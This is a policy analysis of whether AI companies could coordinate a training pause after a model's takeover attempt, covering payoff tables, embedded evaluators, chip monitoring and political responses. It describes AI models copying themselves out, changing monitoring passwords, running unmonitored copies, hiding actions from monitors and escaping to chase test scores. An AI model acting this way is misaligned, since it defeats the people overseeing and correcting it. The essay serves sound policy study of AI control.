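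Each company should decide for itself whether to pause. B's managers can remove its newest model's unsupervised access to internal systems on Tuesday evening, and record that they did so because B trains its models much as A does. C can postpone the release it had planned for two weeks' time, for its own reasons, and announce the delay once it has decided. Neither should ask the other how long it plans to wait, or promise to stay paused until the other restarts.

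D can lawfully carry on. B and C can each say publicly that they think this is reckless, but they should not agree to withhold safety information or business from D until it stops, because that could be an illegal boycott. They can together ask the government to order all three to stop. They can also accept Woodward's offer of a meeting and bring a draft of the agreement they would sign if the law allowed it.

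## Companies that refuse to pause or secretly carry on

D has refused to stop, as the law allows, so B and C must decide whether to pause without it. They also can't be sure of each other, because either could announce a pause and secretly keep training. A company that openly declines to join a pause is a holdout, and a company that joins and secretly breaks it is a defector. B can argue with D now, but if C defected, B would have to find out before it could respond.

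### Why carrying on pays

Suppose B scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 4, according to how good they are for B.

| | All the others pause | At least one other carries on |
|---|---|---|
| B pauses | 3 | 0 |
| B carries on | 4 | 1 |

B scores one point more by carrying on, whatever the others do. If the others reason the same way, everyone scores 1 when they could all have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the real laboratories. It reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

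A takeover attempt could change the scores. If a company carried on, its model might have the same flaw as A's, and customers and courts would be less forgiving if that model went wrong next. Suppose this cuts the score for carrying on while all the others pause from 4 to 2. If *p* is the chance that all the others comply, B can expect 3*p* from pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from carrying on. Pausing is better when *p* is above one half.

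That takes a lot of trust. B has four competitors, and if they decide independently, each must be about 84% likely to comply, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. If B is 95% sure that each of three will comply, it still needs to be 58% sure of the fourth. The incident also has to be frightening enough, because if it cut the payoff of 4 only to 3, B would still do better by carrying on unless it was certain that everyone else would comply.

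*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five changes that make companies more likely to cooperate: they trust one another more, gain more when everyone cooperates, lose less when they cooperate alone, gain less from being the only one that doesn't, or expect a worse result if nobody does. An incident mainly affects the last two. Outside checks can increase trust and also reduce the loss from cooperating alone. If B would learn within days that C was cheating and could restart at once, B's payoff for pausing while C cheats might rise from 0 to 0.5. Pausing would then be worthwhile for B if there were a one-third chance that everyone complies, which requires about a 76% chance for each competitor.

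But checks can backfire if they reveal how good a company's models are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking less care. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. Better information about one another's capabilities can also increase it, because a team that knows it is only just behind has more reason to cut corners. Checks on a pause should therefore show whether B has stopped without showing how good its models are.

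The payoff table gives every company the same scores, although a company that has fallen behind may gain more by carrying on. It also leaves out harm to the public. The 84% figure assumes that the companies decide independently, but C is more likely to stop once it has seen B stop. If all four competitors always acted together, B would need to be only just over 50% sure that they would stop.

In the table, one holdout is also as bad as four, and pausing alone is the worst possible result. That may be too pessimistic for a short delay. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June, but Anthropic still completed the largest stock-market listing on record in November.

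### What the companies have promised

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Anthropic replaced it with goals that it publishes and grades itself on. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who no longer thought unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

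In June, Anthropic came close to promising that it would pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so, which is a weak form of conditional commitment. Such a promise protects a company from scoring 0, because it never has to stop alone. Felstead reports that Anthropic's terms require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others have stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. If B had adopted these terms in the invented case, it could have kept working even if A, C and D had all stopped, because all of them are American.

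Tech Trenches calls the June statement "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one competitor will always refuse. That is a fair objection to a promise that requires everyone to join, but a promise can set a lower threshold. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 countries to ratify it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It came into force without the United States, but this required Russia's ratification and took more than seven years. B could similarly promise to pause once laboratories with 80% of the computing power used for frontier training had stopped. The pause could then go ahead without a few small laboratories, though one with a large enough share of that computing power could still block it.

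Some safety policies make a company's safeguards depend partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that whether it adopted the safety measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. These clauses protect a careful company from being at a disadvantage to less careful competitors. But after an incident, a single company that refused to pause could give all the others an excuse to weaken their safeguards.

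The proposals of November 2026 don't solve this problem. Pachocki's plan for a shared limit, based partly on perplexity (how well a model predicts text), does not specify the milestone that would lift the limit or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The measurements might also cause disputes. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. Companies train on different data and split text into different units, so C could appear to be under the limit when B, with an equally capable model, was over it.

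### Zuckerberg's case for acting alone

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects the idea that companies need to slow down together (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He argues that each company already has good reason to slow down when safety requires it, because users won't want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable when their systems cause harm. Meta delayed its Muse model for several months without asking competitors to do the same. Zuckerberg also supports independent evaluators and wants laboratories to use most of their computing power for products instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement.

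If he is right, the payoff of 4 in the table was never realistic, because a company that carried on with a flawed model would lose customers and be successfully sued. He also has a point that waiting for an industry-wide agreement can become an excuse for doing nothing.

But his argument works best for harm that customers notice and the company can afford to pay for. A's model copied itself out before any customer had used it. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so beyond that point a larger disaster costs its shareholders nothing extra. Meta's example is also about a release, which a company can delay while it keeps training. Even the pledge on computing power would let a company use nearly half of that power for research.

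### Embedded evaluators

Suppose C announces that it has stopped reinforcement learning but secretly continues. B would not find out from C's products, because C could keep the new models unreleased. When METR examined Anthropic's records in the autumn of 2026, it found three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that Anthropic's progress had not sped up.

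An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access to a lab, could look for C's secret run. Amodei wants such evaluators to verify that companies keep their commitments, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because regulators choose bank supervisors, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

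Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's arrangements as of October. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the terms of Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI.

| Laboratory | Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, with six staff | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Can publish findings; Anthropic can make narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly |
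| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, with six staff for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |

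OpenAI's other three evaluators are METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's work comes closest to verifying a pause, since it includes monitoring training runs. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

Evaluators have already found problems that companies had not made public. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review in July and August. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators had not checked OpenAI's claim that it had fixed the flaws affecting its main safeguards.

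METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report understated how much development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR (2026) had also found that a small staff survey and other evidence did not adequately support what Anthropic's February risk report concluded about automated research. These cases suggest that a competitor should not rely on a laboratory's own account of its progress.

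Outsiders still had to take much of METR's November report on trust. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result gives some support to the second reason, though that reason is also convenient for Anthropic.

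For a pause, the evaluator's report could be much simpler, stating only whether C had run any of the work it promised to stop. That would reveal no trade secrets, so an evaluator with access to the list of jobs on C's computers could publish the report every day. C would have to agree to this in advance. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic soon softened its position and disputes parts of that account.

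Money can also compromise an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Faculty's evaluation work and runs a joint business group with Faculty's owner, Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against doing other significant business with the labs they assess.

### Records, chips and staff

Evaluators might see only the computers that C shows them, so B would also want evidence from outside C. Cloud companies know how many chips C rents, and electricity suppliers know how much power its data centres use. Their records could expose a large training run at a site that C had described as idle. The records are much less useful for telling training from ordinary use, because chips draw power in both cases. Reinforcement learning is especially easy to disguise because much of the computing goes into producing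 attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers.

Suppose C has 100,000 chips serving customers and secretly moves 5% of them to reinforcement learning. Over four weeks, those 5,000 chips would provide nearly 3.4 million chip-hours, more than the roughly 2.8 million that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using to train its V3 model in 2024. An auditor could check whether the work C's customers paid for accounts for the time its chips were busy, but C might explain a 5% gap as testing or invent a customer to cover it.

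Monitoring the chips could expose the disguise. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters in their memory for inspectors to examine later. Inspectors could detect training from changes in the parameters, which stay fixed while a model serves customers. If 5% of C's chips held the secret model, 60 snapshots from randomly chosen chips would have about a 95% chance of including it. But if C used only 100 chips for small experiments, the chance would be about 6%, and inspectors would need roughly 3,000 snapshots to reach 95%. They would also miss any chips they didn't know about.

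Chip monitoring was still largely a proposal in 2025. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways of checking compliance, which rely on security features in chips, separate devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. They consider only work that uses thousands of high-end chips. They also warn that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies, so B and C could not have them ready by Tuesday.

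Small experiments are therefore the largest gap, because they could give C better methods for its first large run after the pause without showing up in any outside record. Allowing experiments below a stated size would be better than banning them, since a ban that can't be enforced mostly penalises the companies that obey it.

Staff can report a secret run that doesn't show up in the records. If 50 employees know about it and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is about 64%. If only five know, the chance falls to about 10%. A secret run may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work. Anthropic's own index, which Tech Trenches cites, shows Claude leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

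A report of a secret run also has to reach the other companies. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If C's evaluators worked under the same terms, an engineer at C might tell them about the secret run without B hearing of it. A pause agreement should give evaluators the right to pass such warnings to the other companies immediately.

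### Private pressure on a holdout

Catching defectors doesn't help with D, because D is carrying on openly. Other companies, investors and staff could press D to stop, but there is little evidence that this would work. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but Felstead notes that no laboratory paused. ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* also relays a *Washington Post* finding that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace.

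Cloud suppliers could act fastest. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol, and it was offline for about a month. D would be a far more valuable customer than Parler, and it may own its data centres. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing", according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, but that is a much weaker step than refusing to serve a laboratory that won't slow down.

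Chip suppliers have less immediate power, because the chips D already has would keep working. Nvidia, the most important supplier, also seems unlikely to help, because The Indian Express lists its chief executive, Jensen Huang, among those who disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown.

Business customers could demand an evaluator's report before renewing their contracts with D. That might take months, and some would prefer to buy the better model that D had trained while its competitors were paused. Insurers could refuse to cover a company that ignored a pause, though a wealthy laboratory could carry on without insurance. So far insurers have tended to withdraw from AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

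Investors might punish a pause less than executives fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay, according to WPXI. This is weak evidence, because the shares were joining major indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy them. It also covers only a company that slowed down, and investors in D might be delighted if D overtook its competitors.

Pressure from employees has the best record. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its staff protested. The employees' letter that some credited for the August 2026 pauses may be another example. Amodei describes a quieter form of pressure, in which recruits tell the companies they turned down that a particular safety practice led them to choose Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.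 This is his own account, and most such practices are far less of a burden on a company than a pause.

But staff don't always want their company to slow down. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him, and he returned within a week. D's employees may own shares that would rise if the company took the lead.

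### What B and C could do about D

The first step is to let D show that its methods differ. An outside evaluator could check whether D uses the suspect training step and run A's scenario on D's newest model. If D passed both tests, B and C would have less reason to object to it continuing, although passing would not rule out a different flaw. D's claim would deserve little weight if it refused the tests.

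B would be making a mistake if it abandoned a four-week pause as soon as D refused to stop, even though the payoff table, taken literally, favors doing so. At the four-month doubling rate, the length of task that D's models can complete would grow by about 17% in four weeks, and B could recover from that. Over a six-month pause it would nearly triple, and B's managers would find it hard to stay paused.

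So B and C should each begin the four-week stop whether or not D joins. Each could make any longer pause conditional on D either stopping or passing the evaluator's tests. For the antitrust reasons already given, they should decide on these terms separately unless the law protects an agreement.

Private pressure could work on D during those four weeks only if D relied on others for something it needed every day. If D rented most of its chips, its cloud supplier could refuse to run new training until D accepted the tests. D's engineers could also refuse to work on the next model. If D owned its data centres and its staff wanted to win, customers, insurers and investors would probably act too slowly, and only a government could stop D in time.

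## Whether an incident makes a pause politically possible

A government could order D to stop, but only if enough politicians supported the order. In the invented case, they would learn on Tuesday that one company's model had tried and failed to take control of some computers, and had hurt nobody. They would then have to decide whether this justified halting several of the country's most valuable companies. Long before July 2026, people disagreed about whether a visible failure would make government action possible or change very little.

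### Why a failure could open the way

The American political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials and lobbyists to find out why some ideas become law and others never get a hearing. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that three things happen largely separately: officials notice a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the political mood changes with elections and public opinion. A big change becomes possible when all three line up, which he called a policy window. A crisis can open the window, but it soon closes, because attention moves on or because officials take some small step and feel they have dealt with the problem. Advocates therefore need a proposal ready before the crisis.

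Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and uncommon, does harm or suggests worse harm to come, and becomes known to the public and to officials at about the same time. The last condition matters because it gives the industry no time to prepare its explanation. Groups that want new rules use the event to draw more people into the debate, while groups that benefit from the existing ones try to present it as isolated. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 is a standard example. Congress had argued about oil spills for more than a decade, so it already had draft bills, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill.

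A's incident only partly fits Birkland's description. It is sudden and uncommon, and it suggests worse to come, but A knows about it days before anyone else and can use that time to prepare its own account of what happened.

Kingdon's point about readiness also appears in writing on AI. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that almost nobody is working out what to do after a warning shot, especially if the evidence is ambiguous. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* applies the idea to individuals. Its author was alarmed on first seeing a computer talk, but only because they had already spent years thinking about what that would mean. Someone without that preparation could have seen the same thing and felt no alarm.

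### Why it might change little

The best-known case for pessimism is Nate Soares's *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had advised his allies to treat the Covid-19 pandemic as a practice run, but he judged that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". If governments would not ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more infectious or deadly, even after a pandemic that killed tens of millions, he saw little hope that they would coordinate on AI. Biology should have been the easier case because governments pay for much of the research and few people have a stake in it, whereas AI has enormous commercial forces behind it and its dangers are harder to explain.

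The pandemic was an ambiguous warning, though, because nobody has established that such research caused it. In the comments below the essay, one reader lists dangers that governments did act on, including the September 2001 attacks and the Y2K computer bug. That reader thinks it matters whether the harm is sudden, whether it could affect the decision-makers personally and whether a response already exists. Another replies that controlling AI would require governments to do better than they ever have, so their past successes give little reassurance.

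An earlier episode also counts against Soares's example. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and other dangerous germs at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments. The pause lasted just over three years, although nobody was known to have fallen ill. But the government could stop that work by withholding funds, and it does not fund B's training runs.

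Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, doubts that even the company whose model misbehaved would stop. His 2024 essay *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* describes a hypothetical company whose models do most of its research. One of them evades security, gives itself computing power and starts running unmonitored copies. Staff shut it down, and someone demands that the company withdraw the model.

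Shlegeris then gives a colleague's reply, which he thinks might be reasonable. The colleague argues that nobody knows why the model did it, and that it may just have been imitating stories about AI. Thousands of other copies are doing valuable work without trouble, further training has made the behaviour rarer, and better monitoring should catch the next attempt. The colleague adds that competitors will have equally powerful models within months and the government will not stop them in time, so a company that withdrew its model would only lose influence. Shlegeris thinks the company would be more likely to stop if attempts kept happening, if the model's intentions were blatant, if it was less valuable, or if outsiders had more say.

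This reply works because people can always describe a failed attempt as a minor fault. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern was writing about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose erratic behavior in 2023 struck some people as a warning and others as a bug that Microsoft could easily patch.

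OpenAI responded to the July attack more strongly than Shlegeris feared, withdrawing the prototype and pausing some training for two weeks. But this was a weak test of his argument, because OpenAI had never intended to release the prototype and so gave up little by withdrawing it. After the second escape, in September, OpenAI stopped more of its work, as he would expect when attempts are repeated.

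### The employees' letter and the executives' statements

The best evidence for the optimistic prediction is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of several AI companies published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

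The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with independent verification.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to the copy in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count by company, in which signatories made up an estimated 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. By this estimate, most employees did not sign, and Anthropic, which had said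 the most about the danger, was over-represented. Musk's company was absent.

The signatories also disagreed about what might follow. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan. Soares considered the wording too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would not begin by praising the commutes it could provide. But the milder wording probably attracted more signatures, and Mowshowitz thinks it was the right choice.

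The chief executives went further on 12 September, at least in words. According to Berkowitz's timeline, Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m., and Musk posted "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. In a July essay covered in Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he had already proposed a standards body that would test frontier models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

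None of the companies promised to stop anything. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* points out that no company had named a forthcoming model it would delay or defined what slowing down meant.

Amodei and OpenAI's leaders repeated their appeals on 30 November and asked for binding limits. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by then many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to go further than their leaders and stop training new ones entirely. In July the signatories had asked only for the means to slow down.

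### What the public thought before and after

Support for slowing AI was already high in 2023, when YouGov (2023) asked about a six-month pause and Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours caution. It was still high in Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) and in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The table also includes two polls from the months just before the July attack, an Ipsos survey in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) and an Economist/YouGov poll in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). If the attack changed public opinion, support should have risen afterwards, but the table's only later poll is an AP-NORC poll in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

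| Source | When, and who answered | What the pollsters asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023; 20,810 adults | Support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development"; the question first mentioned technology leaders' fears | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| Axios | July 2023; 1,001 voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Verasight | July–August 2025; 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 67% favour, 16% oppose |
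| Fox News | December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Public Citizen | March 2026; Americans | Whether AI development needs to slow down | 66% agree |
| Tech Newsday | May 2026; Americans | The pace of AI development | 71% too fast |
| **After the attack** | | | |
| Los Angeles Times | Published October 2026; adults | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

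The share answering "too fast" was lower in October than in May, but different pollsters asked the question, so this does not show that support fell. A series with constant wording would be better evidence. In Pew Research Center's (2026) series, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to June 2026, but the latest reading came two weeks before the attack. These polls can show at most that the attack did not create the majority for slowing down.

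In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. People who hold those views might accept a four-week halt to some training, but it would be harder to persuade them to accept an open-ended one.

The polls are also weak evidence of how much people care. Two thirds of Americans could have told a pollster in 2023 that they favoured a pause and then voted on other issues. An incident might matter more by making AI a higher priority for voters than by changing their minds about a pause, and these questions would not detect that.

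### Washington's response

Some politicians treated the incidents as a reason to act. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), issued on 3 September, said that such behaviour should be "a warning shot to us all". House Democrats demanded that Congress cancel a recess to pass AI rules, and John Kennedy, a Republican senator, proposed requiring companies to build a "kill switch" into their models.

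The people who could have made this federal law refused. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax" and said that "whoever wins with AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that industries can "self-regulate" and that hurried rules would lose the race with China. Vice President JD Vance told the companies to stop if they were building Frankenstein, and compared their request for regulation to a Trojan horse.

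David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made the most developed case against the companies. He accuses them of regulatory capture, meaning they want rules that suit them and burden their competitors. In September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was a bid for capture or "an election-season psyop". After Amodei's November proposals, he argued that big laboratories could afford the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models could not.

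Cost is a good objection to auditing everyone, but a pause that covers only frontier laboratories would not affect those small companies. By November the laboratories had partly done what he dared them to do. Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run and OpenAI was holding back a finished model, though no law required either to do so. But Sacks and Vance have a point that a company can stop if it thinks its work is too dangerous.

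On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen wrote that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay had brought "no new laws, no real enforcement", only a voluntary accord signed at the White House. By then, 19 weeks had passed since OpenAI disclosed the attack. That is not long for Congress, which took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and there was a midterm election during that time. Legislation may therefore still have been politically possible. But 19 weeks is nearly five times as long as B and C's provisional stop, and D would have kept training throughout.

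### Other causes

The attack was one of several things that alarmed people in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for new models. Nolan reports that Anthropic then had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials were concerned about similar capabilities.

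By the time the federal government heard about the July attack, it had already imposed its firmest restrictions of the year. It did so because models could help hackers, not because a model had acted against its developer's wishes. If officials care mainly about dangerous capabilities, A's incident would worry them most if it showed that the model could also break into banks or power stations.

The letter had earlier causes too. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and when it endorsed the letter it cited its own research on AI that builds AI. The letter concerns automated research and does not mention the attack. Its organisers would have struggled to agree on wording with several competing companies and collect more than a thousand signatures in a week, so they had probably started before the attack. The attack may have added signatures and attention.

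Another cause by September was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post viewed more than 172 million times. The demands from House Democrats and the executives' statements followed within days. His resignation seems to have moved Congress faster than the break-in had, perhaps because a person accusing an employer is easier to understand than a swarm of agents cheating on a test.

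The effect of the attack itself is clearest among people who already followed AI closely. Amodei says he changed his mind because of the attack and the faster progress since the summer. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Mowshowitz writes that before the attack he would have opposed forcing laboratories to slow down, and that afterwards he thought OpenAI might need to halt. These reactions fit the idea that an event mainly moves people who have prepared for it. That is less encouraging for passing a law, because a law needs support from people who have not prepared.

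### Two accidents in other industries

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Uber stopped its road tests everywhere, and eight days later Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state.

A few other companies stopped too. Toyota suspended its tests on American public roads, saying that the crash might affect its test drivers emotionally. The start-up nuTonomy stopped in Boston at the city's request. Nvidia, which supplied chips to Uber, also paused, although its chief executive pointed out that Uber had developed its own driving software. Waymo, the leading developer, and General Motors' Cruise carried on. Waymo's chief executive said he was confident that his company's cars would have coped with such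 a situation, and within ten days of the crash Waymo announced a plan to buy up to 20,000 more cars.

Waymo may well have been right. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that Uber's safety driver had been watching her phone, that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and that the software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. These faults were largely Uber's own. Uber returned to the road after nine months, and Congress passed no law on self-driving cars.

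The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led to a much wider halt. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in one of its reactors, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. Part of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and nobody died in the accident, but more than 100,000 people left the area.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, then issued no new operating licences until February 1980, when it let a reactor in Tennessee load fuel and run at low power. The first full-power licence came in August, 17 months after the accident. Reactors already in operation mostly kept running, but the owners of those built by Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the damaged reactor, agreed to shut them down for changes. Most of these restarted within months. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island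 stayed closed until 1985.

Investigators also found that a valve had stuck open in the same way in 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also built by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there made a similar mistake with the cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had warned colleagues, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. One company's near miss was good evidence about another company's reactor, and B and C must judge whether A's incident is good evidence about their own models.

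American utilities had been cancelling reactor orders for several years before the accident that people often blame for ending reactor construction. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly, and costs were rising. The number of operating reactors still rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990, because companies finished reactors they had already started. The licensing pause is easier to attribute to the accident than the long decline in construction is.

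The reactor accident had a wider effect than the Uber crash, even though the crash killed someone. Two differences between the cases explain this better than visible harm does. A single federal body licensed every new reactor and could withhold a licence without a new law, while no such body licensed self-driving cars. Regulators could also identify the reactors that shared the design, whereas each car company had written its own software. Frontier laboratories train their models in similar ways, so they resemble the reactors on this point, but in 2026 their regulation was closer to that of self-driving cars.

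### Which features of an incident would matter

**Visible harm** would still help by making the event harder to dismiss. Amodei admits that the July attack is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The same will often be true of a takeover attempt that is caught. If A's model had shut down a hospital's computers for a day while spreading, politicians could have talked about the patients affected rather than server logs. But harm also draws attention to repairs and compensation, and people may learn just as much about the next attempt from one that failed.

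**Clear intent** would weaken the reply that Shlegeris describes. The July agents were apparently after a test score, so people could treat the attack as cheating that went too far. A's model opened accounts to pay for its servers and changed the monitoring passwords, which is harder to explain as a bug. The evidence would be stronger if the model had written down a plan to keep control and then followed it. If intent only becomes clear after weeks of replays, the press may have moved on to other stories by then.

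The timing of the attempt matters. An early attempt by a weak model is easy to laugh at, while a later one by a much stronger model might not be caught. Its timing relative to elections matters too. In September, with the midterms 51 days away, Berkowitz said legislators saw votes to be won by being tough on AI, but Sacks could also dismiss the warnings as electioneering. A crisis just after an election would be harder to dismiss as electioneering, and a new Congress would have longer to act. In either case, the bill would have to be written before the crisis.

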